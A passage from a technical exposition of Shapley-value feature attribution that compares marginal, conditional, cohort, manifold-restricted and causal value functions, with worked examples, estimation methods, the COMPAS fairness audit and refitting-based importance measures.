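### The six models under conditional replacement

In the bank example, each count determines the other, so the calculation never uses the hybrids (0, 1) and (1, 0). For the applicant at (1, 1), v(x₁), v(x₂) and v(both) are therefore all 2 under every model. If half the applicants have missed no payments and half have missed one, the average score is 1. Whichever count comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each count gets a credit of 0.5 under all six models.

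To see what happens when the correlation is imperfect, take again two jointly normal features, scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of r. As before, x₁ averages r among rows with x₂ = 1. To explain the input (1, 1) under model A = 2x₁, we need

v(neither) = 0  
v(x₁) = 2  
v(x₂) = 2r  
v(both) = 2

and the credits are

φ₁ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 2r) = 2 − r  
φ₂ = ½(2r − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = r

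For model D = 4x₁ − 2x₂, v(x₁) is 4 − 2r and v(x₂) is 4r − 2, so

φ₁ = ½(4 − 2r) + ½{ 2 − (4r − 2) } = 4 − 3r  
φ₂ = ½(4r − 2) + ½{ 2 − (4 − 2r) } = 3r − 2

| Model | Marginal replacement, r = 0.9 | Conditional replacement, r = 0.9 | Conditional replacement, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2x₁ | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 | 1, 1 |
| B = 2x₂ | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |
| C = x₁ + x₂ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| D = 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 4, −2 | 1.3, 0.7 | 1, 1 |
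| E = 2max(x₁, x₂) | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.82 | 1, 1 |
| F = 2min(x₁, x₂) | 1.18, 1.18 | 1.18, 1.18 | 1, 1 |

E and F differ from C at r = 0.9 because their average outputs aren't 0 when the features sometimes disagree, which changes the total to explain.

For any linear model (1 + k)x₁ + (1 − k)x₂, marginal replacement gives credits of 1 + k and 1 − k, while conditional replacement gives 1 + k(1 − r) and 1 − k(1 − r). Conditional replacement therefore shrinks the part of the split that depends on k, which training leaves arbitrary, to 1 − r times its size under marginal replacement.

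This makes a large difference to the range of credits among nearly equally accurate linear models. With an error allowance of 1% of the outcome's variance and a correlation of 0.99, a feature's marginal credit could move by 0.71 in either direction. By the same calculation, its conditional credit can move by only

√{ (ε/2) × (1/(1 + r) + 1 − r) } ≈ 0.05

At a correlation of 0.999, the limits are 2.24 for marginal replacement and still 0.05 for conditional replacement.

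The drawback of this stability is that x₂ gets a credit of 0.9 under model A at r = 0.9, although changing it would not change the output. Conditional replacement measures how much information a feature carries about the output. Whether a feature that the model ignores should get any credit is a separate dispute.

### Two tests on real data

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* that conditional replacement gives the same explanation for any two models that make the same predictions on the data. To test this on census records, they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for using the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. With marginal replacement, the importance of sex fell to zero in the second version, while conditional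 replacement gave similar explanations for both.

They also showed that if a model predicts the true probabilities, v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, so the credits describe the data as much as the model. To check this, they trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken each of ten other drugs. With ten yes-or-no features, they could estimate the conditional distributions directly from the data.

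They then trained a separate forest for every subset of the ten features and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the conditional scores for the original forest. SHAP's method for tree models did not show the same agreement, so an analyst shouldn't assume that its path-dependent option performs conditional replacement.

### Drawing the missing values

Most datasets have too many combinations of values for direct counting, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional distributions. If income is recorded to the dollar, perhaps nobody else in the dataset has the applicant's exact income, let alone both her income and her debts.

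One approach is to draw plausible values for the missing features, run the model on each completed input and average the outputs. Aas, Jullum and Løland proposed three ways to do this:

- The Gaussian method treats the features as jointly normal. The analyst estimates their means, variances and covariances once, and standard formulas then give the distribution of the missing features for any subset S. Ten features require only 65 estimated numbers, but the method can't represent categories and may fill in a negative income.
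- The copula method first converts each feature's ranks to normal scores, applies the Gaussian method to those and converts the results back. This keeps each feature's own distribution, however skewed, and restricts only how the features vary together.
- The kernel method, also called the empirical method, gives each training row a weight that falls with its distance from the applicant on the features in S. It takes the missing values from these rows and computes a weighted average of the outputs. It needs enough rows close to the applicant for every subset.

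The kernel method still makes hybrids, since it may pair the applicant's x₂ of 1.0 with an x₁ from a row whose x₂ was 1.1. Mase and colleagues note that it gives positive weight to combinations nobody has observed and needs a scaling parameter for each subset.

Generative models don't assume that the features' distribution has a particular shape. Frye and colleagues, for example, use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent each row by a few hidden numbers and to produce realistic rows from them. Such a model can handle complicated dependence between features, but it gives the analyst a second black box to check.

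An imperfect fill-in model brings back the problem that it was meant to solve. Take the bank model with k = 75 and m = −24, which returns 52 at (1, 0) and −98 at (0, 1). Suppose the fill-in model is right 99% of the time but makes the records disagree in the other 1%. Then

v(x₁) = 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 52 = 2.50  
v(x₂) = 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × (−98) = 1.00

If the average score is 1 and the applicant's score is 2, the credits are 1.25 and −0.25 instead of 0.5 and 0.5. The more erratic the explained model is on inputs far from the data, the more accurate the fill-in model has to be.

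### Predicting the output from the known features

The other approach runs the explained model only on real rows, never on hybrids. Because the average of a set of outputs is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from them, an analyst can estimate v(S) by training a regression to predict f(x) from the features in S alone. For model A, regressing the output on x₂ gives a slope of 2r, so v(x₂) = 2r as before.

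In separate regression, the analyst trains one such model for each subset. With 14 features, that means 16,382 regressions, not counting the empty and full subsets.

Surrogate regression trains a single model for all subsets of features. The analyst copies each row many times, hides a different set of features in each copy and adds markers that show which ones are hidden. With three features, each row becomes six. The surrogate learns to predict the original model's output from the remaining features. Frye and colleagues found this simpler and more stable than their generative model but less flexible, because each model being explained needs its own surrogate. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics object in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) that the surrogate is harder to train than the model being explained, since the surrogate has to predict well from every subset.

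*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) makes separate regression faster with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of training rows and their outcomes as part of its input and predicts the outcomes for new rows in one pass. The analyst can therefore give it a different subset of columns each time without further training.

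### How accurate the estimates are

An analyst who generates the data knows the true credits. Olsen and Christensen drew 1,000 training rows with eight normally distributed features and explained 250 predictions of a model with curved effects and interactions. The Gaussian and copula methods were the most accurate, as expected, since the data met their assumptions. These methods became much less accurate when Olsen and Christensen replaced the normal distribution with a skewed one. Among the other methods, generative models did best when the correlation between neighbouring features was 0 or 0.3, and TabPFN did best when it was 0.5 or 0.9.

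On real data, nobody knows the true v(S), but a measure from Frye and colleagues still allows a comparison. It is the mean squared difference between the model's output on test rows and the estimate v̂(S), averaged over subsets. For each subset,

E[(f − v̂)²] = E[(f − v)²] + E[(v − v̂)²]

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when we know only the features in S, and it is the same for every method. So if one method scores lower than another, its estimates are closer to the true v(S), and the gap between the two scores is the difference in their mean squared errors. Scores can't be compared across datasets.

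| Dataset | Features | Average correlation | Marginal replacement | Variational autoencoder | TabPFN, separate regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (continuous features) | 7 | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.182 | 1.136 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.093 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census records) | 14 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

The correlations cover only continuous features, so the 0.06 for the census records excludes their categorical features. On the abalone data, where the measurements of each shellfish are closely correlated, marginal replacement estimates the conditional averages very poorly. The choice among the more careful methods matters far less there.

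TabPFN did worse on the wine data than Olsen and Christensen's summary suggests. They describe it as slightly worse than tree-based regressions when the explained model's output changes in jumps. The explained model there was a random forest, and separate regression with random forests scored 0.071. TabPFN scored 0.129, which closes only about a fifth of the gap between marginal replacement and the random forest regression. Following an earlier comparison by Olsen and colleagues, they advise choosing a regression similar in type to the model being explained.

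TabPFN saves a lot of time. On a version of the abalone data with one extra feature, it took about 4 minutes, while the autoencoder took 12 hours. On the census records, it took three days, while the best method took 35. Olsen and Christensen ran TabPFN on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors, so the times aren't strictly comparable.

TabPFN accepts missing values, but giving it all the data once and marking the unknown features as missing performed badly. Olsen and Christensen suspect this is because the artificial datasets it was trained on rarely had entire columns missing.

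### Cohort Shapley

Mase and colleagues avoid fill-in models altogether. Their method, cohort Shapley, averages the model's predictions over real cases that resemble the target, the person or thing whose prediction we want to explain. It has four steps:

1. For each feature, decide which values count as similar to the target's. For a yes-or-no feature, this means the same value. For income, it could mean within $5,000, within 10%, or in the same band.
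2. For each subset S, find every case that is similar to the target on all the features in S. This is the cohort for S. With no features known, the cohort is the whole dataset.
3. Set v(S) to the average prediction in the cohort. The target always belongs to its own cohort, so no cohort is empty.
4. Apply the Shapley formula.

The method needs only a table of cases and their predictions, so an outsider can use it without access to the model. Mase and colleagues used it to audit a proprietary score of defendants' risk of reoffending.

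Their worked example has three features that can each be 0 or 1. The combination (1, 1, 0) is impossible, and the other seven are equally common. The model is f = x₁ − 2x₂, which doesn't use x₃. It predicts 0 for the target, (0, 0, 0).

| Features known | Cases in the cohort | Predictions | Average v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All seven | 0, 0, −2, −2, 1, 1, −1 | −3/7 |
| x₁ | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 0, 0, −2, −2 | −1 |
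| x₂ | 000, 001, 100, 101 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| x₃ | 000, 010, 100 | 0, −2, 1 | −1/3 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 000, 001 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 000, 010 | 0, −2 | −1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 000, 100 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 000 | 0 | 0 |

With the weights for three features, the credit for x₁ is

φ₁ = ⅓(−1 + 3/7) + ⅓(0 − 1/2) + ⅙(0 − 1/2) + ⅙(−1 + 1/3) = −139/252 ≈ −0.55

In the same way, x₂ gets 239/252, or about 0.95, and x₃ gets 2/63, or about 0.03. The three credits sum to 3/7, the difference between the target's prediction and the average.

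If (1, 1, 0) were possible and as common as the other combinations, the features would be independent and the credits would be −0.5, 1 and 0. Because that combination is missing, learning that x₃ is 0 changes which values of x₁ and x₂ are likely. This raises the average prediction from −3/7 to −1/3, which is why x₃ gets a small credit.

Cohort Shapley also corrects the result in the haulage firm example, where the single-feature comparison gave an employee's permit a credit of −1. The model predicts 0 for every real employee, so every cohort averages 0 and every feature gets a credit of 0.

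### How similar is similar enough

Cohorts shrink quickly as more features become known. Splitting each of the 13 features in the Boston data into just two bands gives 8,192 possible combinations, but the data cover only 506 areas, so many of the averages rest on a few cases. If predictions within a cohort have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an average over four cases has a standard error of about 5 points.

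The definition of similarity can by itself determine how much credit each feature gets. Suppose no two applicants have the same income or the same debts, and we count only exact matches as similar. Matching on any one feature then leaves only the target in the cohort, so the first feature added accounts for the whole difference from the average. Each feature comes first equally often, so all features get equal credit, even one that the model doesn't use and that is independent of everything else. If the definition is so loose that all applicants count as similar, every cohort is the whole dataset and every feature gets zero credit.

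Wide bands also leave part of the prediction unexplained, because the credits sum to the final cohort's average prediction minus the overall average. Suppose an applicant has a predicted default risk of 0.30, the people similar to her on every feature average 0.24, and all applicants average 0.15. Her prediction is 0.15 above the overall average, but the credits sum to only 0.09.

Mase and colleagues cite work on related problems where three to five bands per feature were enough for roughly linear relationships and about ten were enough for mildly curved ones. They concede that the bands can seem arbitrary but consider them more transparent than a fill-in model, because anyone can look up who the applicant was compared with. An analyst should still repeat the calculation with narrower and wider bands, and report both the credits and the cohort sizes.

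Another difficulty with every version of conditional replacement is that correlated features share importance, as Mase and colleagues describe it. If the bank stored the same count in ten columns, each would get a tenth of the credit. The most important fact about an applicant could then rank below several minor ones.

### ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues wanted to keep the function question but ask it only about plausible inputs. Their method, ManifoldShap, starts from a region Z of inputs that the analyst considers realistic. Its value function is

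v(S) = E[f(X) given that someone sets X_S to x_S, and X lies in Z]

If we treat the model's inputs as values that can be set separately, this method amounts to marginal replacement without the unrealistic hybrids. The analyst trains a classifier to recognise inputs in Z, makes hybrids in the usual way, discards those outside Z and averages the model's outputs on the rest. Taufiq and colleagues suggest several choices for Z, including the smallest region that holds a given share of the data, such as 99.9%.

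They prove that if two models' outputs differ by at most δ inside Z, their values of v(S) also differ by at most δ, however much the outputs differ elsewhere. Conditional replacement doesn't guarantee this, because its averages include rare inputs outside Z, where a model's outputs could be enormous.

One test of the method used two simulated features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returns x₁. A manipulated version of the model also adds 5x₂, but only outside a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data. The test measured how often x₂ got more credit than x₁, ignoring signs, across 500 explained predictions.

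| Method | Original model | Manipulated model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 0% | More than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

Conditional replacement gave x₂ the larger credit in more than 30% of cases for the original model. This follows from the definition of conditional credit, though Taufiq and colleagues count it as misleading. For a model that returns x₁, the conditional credits are x₁ − rx₂/2 and rx₂/2, and the second is larger whenever x₁ lies between 0 and rx₂. At a correlation of 0.85, this happens 32% of the time. Taufiq and colleagues treated the answer to the function question as the truth, so their test can't show that conditional replacement is a bad way to answer the information question.

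ManifoldShap resembles marginal replacement when correlations are weak and conditional replacement when they are strong. We can calculate this for model A at (1, 1), with normal features and Z as the smallest region that holds 99.9% of the data:

| Correlation r | Marginal replacement | ManifoldShap | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 0 | 1.99, 0.01 | 1.50, 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 2, 0 | 1.74, 0.26 | 1.15, 0.85 |
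| 0.9 | 2, 0 | 1.59, 0.41 | 1.10, 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 2, 0 | 1.09, 0.91 | 1.01, 0.99 |

At a correlation of 0.99, setting x₂ to 1 leaves only values of x₁ between about 0.5 and 1.5 inside Z. Setting x₂ therefore tells us nearly as much about x₁ as observing x₂ would. The method barely addresses the function question at this point, although it is still defined in terms of setting values. For the bank's identical counts, it gives 0.5 and 0.5 under all six models, exactly as conditional replacement does. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the credits become less faithful to the function when realistic inputs occupy only a thin part of the space.

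The credits also depend on the size of Z. At a correlation of 0.85, shrinking Z from 99.9% to 95% of the data changes the credits under model A from 1.74 and 0.26 to 1.46 and 0.54. A smaller region protects better against manipulation but makes the credits reflect the function less closely, and the analyst can't determine from the data alone how to balance the two.

### Confidence intervals

All these methods return a single number for each feature, even when it rests on few data. Gnasso developed confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole dataset. The measure starts from how well someone who knows only the features in S could predict the model's output:

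V(S) = −E[(f(X) − v(S))²]

A feature's importance is its Shapley value under V, which is the average reduction in squared error from learning the feature's value. For a linear model whose features are independent with variance 1, the importance is the feature's squared coefficient.

Gnasso's procedure splits the data into three parts and estimates the features' joint distribution, by default with the copula method, on two of them. On the third, it draws random feature orders and missing values to estimate each row's contribution to the importance. The parts then change roles until every row has a contribution. The importance is the average contribution, and the 95% interval is

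average ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of the contributions) / √n

where n is the number of rows. One correction is necessary. An average over a few random draws misses the true v(S) by some amount, and squaring this error inflates the result, as it does with extrapolation errors in permutation importance. Gnasso divides the draws into two halves, computes v(S) from each and multiplies the two differences from f(x) instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out.

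In 100 simulations with 500 rows and five independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time. But when x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true values only 73% and 68% of the time over 60 simulations. For x₂, the rate had already fallen to 78% at a correlation of 0.6.

Gnasso reports that with more data the estimates converge on the true values, but the formula still understates how much they vary from sample to sample. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance value for the whole group of correlated features, or measuring the variation by resampling the data.

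The intervals also depend on the estimated distribution. The copula method can't represent features that move together more closely at low values than at high ones. In a simulation with such features, the intervals for the two features contained the true importance 80% and 88% of the time.

These intervals apply to a whole dataset, so an applicant can't use them to judge how certain her own credits are. For cohort Shapley, Mase and colleagues compute intervals for individuals with the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times with different random weights on the cases. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty from a limited sample, but not the effect of how the similarity bands were chosen.

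Conditional importance is above zero for any feature that helps to predict the model's output, even if only through its correlation with another feature. With enough data, nearly every column in a correlated table would therefore pass the significance test, whether or not the model uses it. Gnasso applied the method to a model that predicts the strength of concrete from eight features, using 800 samples, and found that all eight had importance significantly above zero.

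## Deciding whether a feature the model does not use may receive credit

Model A = 2x₁ does not use x₂. When the two features have a correlation of 0.9, conditional replacement still gives x₂ a credit of 0.9 out of a total of 2 at (1, 1), while marginal replacement gives it zero. Some researchers regard the 0.9 as a mistake, and others as the reason to use conditional replacement.

### Setting an input and observing it

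Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal replacement on the ground that changing an input to a model is an intervention. Suppose a hidden common cause makes x₁, x₂ and x₃ rise and fall together. If we observe a high x₁, we also expect high values of x₂ and x₃, so part of the change in the expected output is due to those two features. If we set x₁ to a high value ourselves, x₂ and x₃ keep their usual distribution, and any change in the output is due to x₁. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting a value, to distinguish it from observing one. For any set of features S, the argument gives

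E[output given do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest stands for the other features, drawn from their overall joint distribution. The right-hand side is the value function for marginal replacement.

The equation depends on separating the applicant's real features from the numbers that someone enters into the model. A change in her actual income may change her debts, but typing a different income into the bank's program leaves the debts field as it was. The analyst therefore needs to know only that the inputs determine the output, not how the features affect each other. If this is right, marginal replacement is the correct method in itself, although Lundberg and Lee had presented it as a convenient approximation to conditional replacement. Janzing and colleagues consider conditional estimates the wrong quantity, and they wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP by making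 those estimates more accurate.

### The dummy requirement

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from an axiom. They call a feature a dummy if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the other features' values, and they require every dummy to get zero credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi's requirement is stricter than Shapley's dummy axiom, which applies to the value function v, not the model f. Under conditional replacement, learning x₂ raises the expected output of model A from 0 to 1.8, so x₂ contributes to v. Crediting x₂ is therefore consistent with Shapley's axiom but violates Sundararajan and Najmi's requirement.

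A feature the model does not use can receive a lot of credit. In one example, nearly all the rows are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, and a tiny share are (5, 5). The model squares the second feature and ignores the first. It returns 25 at (5, 5), while its average output is about 2.5. Either feature alone identifies the rare case, so each gets half the difference, or about 11.25.

Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor checking a model for fairness could see a large credit for a feature the model ignores and wrongly conclude that the model uses it. In their lasso model of diabetes, which uses only three of its ten features, conditional replacement gave credit to the other seven. Correlation may not account for all of that credit, because they averaged over patients with similar values, and small groups of patients push the credits towards equality.

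### Why an auditor may want the credit

The causal argument is sound for the function question, but a score that must be zero for every unused feature can be useless in an audit. Lenders have practised "redlining", exploiting the association between race and other information, such as where people live. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood and omits race, any method that works by changing the model's inputs gives race zero credit, so the model passes the audit. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) object to this standard, known as "fairness through unawareness", in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*.

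Kumar and colleagues call this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. In their account, Adler and co-authors hold that a feature's information can reach a model through other features that predict that feature, while Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the model's function.

Chen and colleagues show indirect influence in health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, conditional replacement gave it credit and reduced the credit for the other features. They suggest using this effect to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, but acknowledge that an analyst could also find features that stand in for the sensitive one by looking at the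 correlations.

### The COMPAS audit

Mase and colleagues applied cohort Shapley to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending within two years on a scale of 1 to 10. The data came from Broward County, Florida. The tool didn't use race as an input. Its formula is proprietary, so they couldn't have run it on changed inputs.

The study covered 5,278 Black and White defendants, and a rating of 5 or more counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The explanation used five features: race, gender, age group, number of prior convictions and whether the current charge was a felony. Race received positive credit for every Black defendant and negative credit for every White defendant.

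Cohort Shapley needs only one number per person, so it can also explain actual reoffending and the errors in the predictions. The table lists the average credit for race.

| Quantity explained | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend (1 or 0) | 0.067 | −0.101 |
| Reoffended (1 or 0) | 0.032 | −0.048 |
| Reoffended minus predicted | −0.035 | 0.054 |
| Wrongly predicted to reoffend (1 or 0) | 0.022 | −0.033 |

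We can compare the credits in the top row with the total difference between the groups. The average credits for all five features add up to 0.098 for Black defendants and −0.148 for White defendants, so the share predicted to reoffend is 24.6 percentage points higher for Black defendants. Race accounts for 16.8 of those points and prior convictions for 4.0.

These numbers don't establish that COMPAS discriminates. Mase and colleagues draw no conclusion about its fairness, and they warn that a variable missing from their data could change the size or even the sign of the effects. With only five features in the table, race may get credit for anything else COMPAS uses that differs between racial groups. Race also gets credit in explaining actual reoffending, so part of its credit for the predictions reflects a difference in the recorded outcomes.

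People also disagree about what a fair score would be. If two groups reoffend at different rates and positive predictions are right equally often in both, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, except in trivial cases. A credit for race doesn't help anyone choose between these standards.

A credit near zero doesn't prove that a model is fair either. For women, gender's credit averaged −0.002 for the predictions but −0.085 for actual reoffending. The women reoffended less often than their other features would suggest, and the predictions barely reflected this. Learning that a defendant was a woman therefore lowered the expected value of "reoffended minus predicted" by 0.083, so the tool tended to overestimate women's risk.

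### Neither choice is free

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". Marginal replacement relies on hybrids, while conditional replacement requires the analyst to model how the features vary together and decide which ones to include in the explanation.

The decision about which features to include can change the result even if the model stays the same. Take model A at (1, 1), with a correlation of 0.9, and suppose the table holds a second copy of x₂. Then x₁ comes first in one-third of the orders, where it adds 2. In the rest it adds only the 0.2 that x₂ leaves unexplained, so

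φ₁ = ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 0.2 = 0.8

The two copies of x₂ get 0.6 each. Duplicating an unused column has lowered the credit for the only feature the model uses from 1.1 to 0.8. With nine copies of x₂, that credit would fall to 0.38. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same function could therefore disagree if one included a perfect stand-in for a sensitive feature and the other didn't. An audited company could exploit this by adding redundant columns to the table.

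Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are generally unsuitable for measuring feature importance. Chen and colleagues reply that each value function is meaningful for the right purpose, and test this on two cases.

For credit risk, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by the credit each received, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

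This result was almost guaranteed because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so each marginal credit is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The test also assumed that an applicant could change any feature, including age, while the others stayed fixed. It confirms that marginal credits describe the function, but it doesn't show that they are good advice for applicants.

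In a biology experiment, Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, trained a lasso to predict it, and ranked the genes by the average size of their credits. The ranking from conditional replacement included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff in the list. Conditional replacement gives some credit to genes that matter but that the lasso left out. It also credits genes that are merely correlated with a gene that matters, which is acceptable in a shortlist for laboratory tests but not in a list of causes.

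### Adding causes

Conditional replacement uses the correlation between two features without regard to where it comes from. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead ask what would happen to the prediction if someone changed the real feature and its effects on other features followed. Their value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S)]

Heskes and colleagues use the same notation as Janzing and colleagues for a different intervention. For Janzing and colleagues, intervening means typing a new number into the bank's program, whereas for Heskes and colleagues it means changing the applicant's actual record, which also changes anything that depends on the record.

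Take model B = 2x₂, which ignores the bank's count, and suppose the agency gets its count from the bank with some errors, so that x₁ causes x₂. As in the earlier calculations, both counts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For an applicant at (1, 1),

v(neither) = 0  
v(x₁) = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8  
v(x₂) = 2  
v(both) = 2

and the credits are

φ₁ = ½(1.8 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.9  
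φ₂ = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.8) = 1.1

Conditional replacement gives the same numbers here. But if the bank gets its count from the agency instead, changing the bank's count does not change the agency's, so v(x₁) is 0 and the credits are 0 and 2.

Frye, Feige and Rowat (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, use causal knowledge in another way. They keep conditional replacement but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂, the only such order starts with x₁, which adds 1.8 and leaves 0.2 for x₂. Heskes and colleagues compare the methods for four possible explanations of the same correlation. With our numbers, the credits for x₁ and x₂ under model B are:

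| Source of the correlation | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's count causes the agency's | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 1.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 1.1 |
| The agency's count causes the bank's | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both have a common cause | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0, 2 |
| Each affects the other | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.1 |

In the causal column, an unused feature gets credit only if changing it would change a feature the model uses. So under model A, x₂ keeps its credit of 0.9 if the agency's count causes the bank's, and loses it if the bank's count causes the agency's.

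Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal replacement gave similar explanations for both predictions, crediting mainly temperature, even though 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values credited mainly the season, as the cause of the temperature, while causal values credited both. Heskes and colleagues prefer the causal explanation as more natural, but say that user studies still have to confirm its value.

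### What the causal methods assume

The calculation for model B assumes that the bank's count affects the agency's and that nothing else affects both. If part of the correlation instead comes from a common cause, such as a lender that reports to both the bank and the agency, setting the bank's count to 1 might raise the agency's average count only to a. The credits would then be a and 2 − a. Any value of a from 0 to 0.9 fits the same data on past applicants, so the analyst needs an experiment or outside knowledge to determine the credits.

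For larger tables, Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst to sort the features into ordered groups, with causes before effects. Within each group, the analyst must say whether any remaining correlation comes from a common cause or from features that affect each other. For the bike data, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then all the weather measurements. The analyst must also estimate the conditional distributions, using the same methods as before.

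Asymmetric values need only a partial order of the features, and they solve the duplicate-column problem. An analyst who knows that one column is a copy of another can place the copy after the original in every order, so that the copy gets zero credit and the other credits stay the same.

But the ordering can change the credits even when there is no causal effect. Heskes and colleagues consider two independent features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model that returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a credit of 0.25. If the analyst declares that x₁ comes before x₂, even though x₁ has no effect on x₂, the asymmetric credits become 0 and 0.5. Kumar and colleagues also consider this dependence on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

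A causal explanation's assumptions are often its weakest part. Sarpong and Commey observe that papers rarely state the conditions under which an attribution is causal, and that these conditions are met even less often.

### Credit for the links between features

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2021), in *Shapley Flow*, object that all these methods split the same credit between causes and their effects. Under causal Shapley values, a feature can lose credit just because the table also includes something it affects. Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph rather than to its features. When an arrow is switched off, the feature at its end still responds to the baseline value of the feature at its start.

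Suppose the agency copies the bank's count exactly, and we explain the applicant at (1, 1) against (0, 0). For the four linear models, the credits are:

| Model | Bank's count → agency's count | Bank's count → score | Agency's count → score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2x₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B = 2x₂ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C = x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D = 4x₁ − 2x₂ | −2 | 4 | −2 |

For every model, the credits on the two arrows into the score sum to 2, and so do the credits on the two arrows that leave the bank's count. The sum of all three has no meaning because it double-counts the credit that flows from the bank's count through the agency's.

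The arrows leaving the bank's count together give the effect of correcting the applicant's bank record. The arrows into the score describe the function, and they still depend on which model the bank happened to train.

Wang and colleagues use the graph to reconcile the two sides of the dispute. Marginal replacement explains the bank's program alone. If we treat the program and the agency's copying as one larger system, the bank's count is the only input, so crediting the count is faithful to that system. But the analyst needs a complete causal graph of the features, which few banks or hospitals have.

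### Matching the method to the question

An analyst can choose by asking what someone will do with the credits:

- To debug the function, use marginal replacement or a single baseline. A feature that the code ignores should get zero. If the credits depend on hybrids far from the data, report this, since the behaviour may be real but irrelevant to normal use.
- To advise a person what to change, start with the changes that she can make and work out what else they would affect. Then run the model on the complete new record. Neither kind of credit can replace this step, since marginal replacement ignores knock-on effects and conditional replacement can credit a record that the model ignores.
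- To audit for proxies, use conditional replacement and include the sensitive feature even if the model doesn't. Explain the errors as well as the predictions, publish the list of features, and repeat the calculation without near-duplicates. If the sensitive feature gets credit, find out which inputs carry the information and whether there is a good reason to use them. Causal values are harder to apply here. Mase and colleagues cite the maxim "no causation without manipulation", and it is unclear what it would mean to change a defendant's race while keeping him otherwise the same person.
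- To learn about the world, use conditional replacement to list features that carry information about the outcome, and check first that the model predicts the outcome well. To call one of them a cause, the analyst needs an experiment, or causal assumptions defensible without the model.

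## Refitting without the feature, and removing correlated features together

An analyst who wants to learn about the world rather than about one trained model can train a new model without the feature instead of altering inputs. If the new model predicts as well as the old one, the feature added nothing to what the other features already provided. Refitting avoids hybrid inputs, but it can make two correlated features both look unimportant, because each can stand in for the other.

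### Three ways to take a feature away

Three procedures measure how much worse the predictions become without a feature:

- Drop and refit. The analyst deletes the column, trains a new model on the remaining ones and compares the two models' errors on the same held-out rows. Statisticians call this LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", where a covariate is a feature.
- Shuffle and refit. The analyst shuffles the column in the training data and trains a new model on the result. The column is now noise, so the new model learns to ignore it.
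- Redraw without refitting. The analyst keeps the original model and replaces the feature in each row with a random value from its distribution given the other features.

Permutation importance shuffles the column too, but keeps the original model, which still relies on it.

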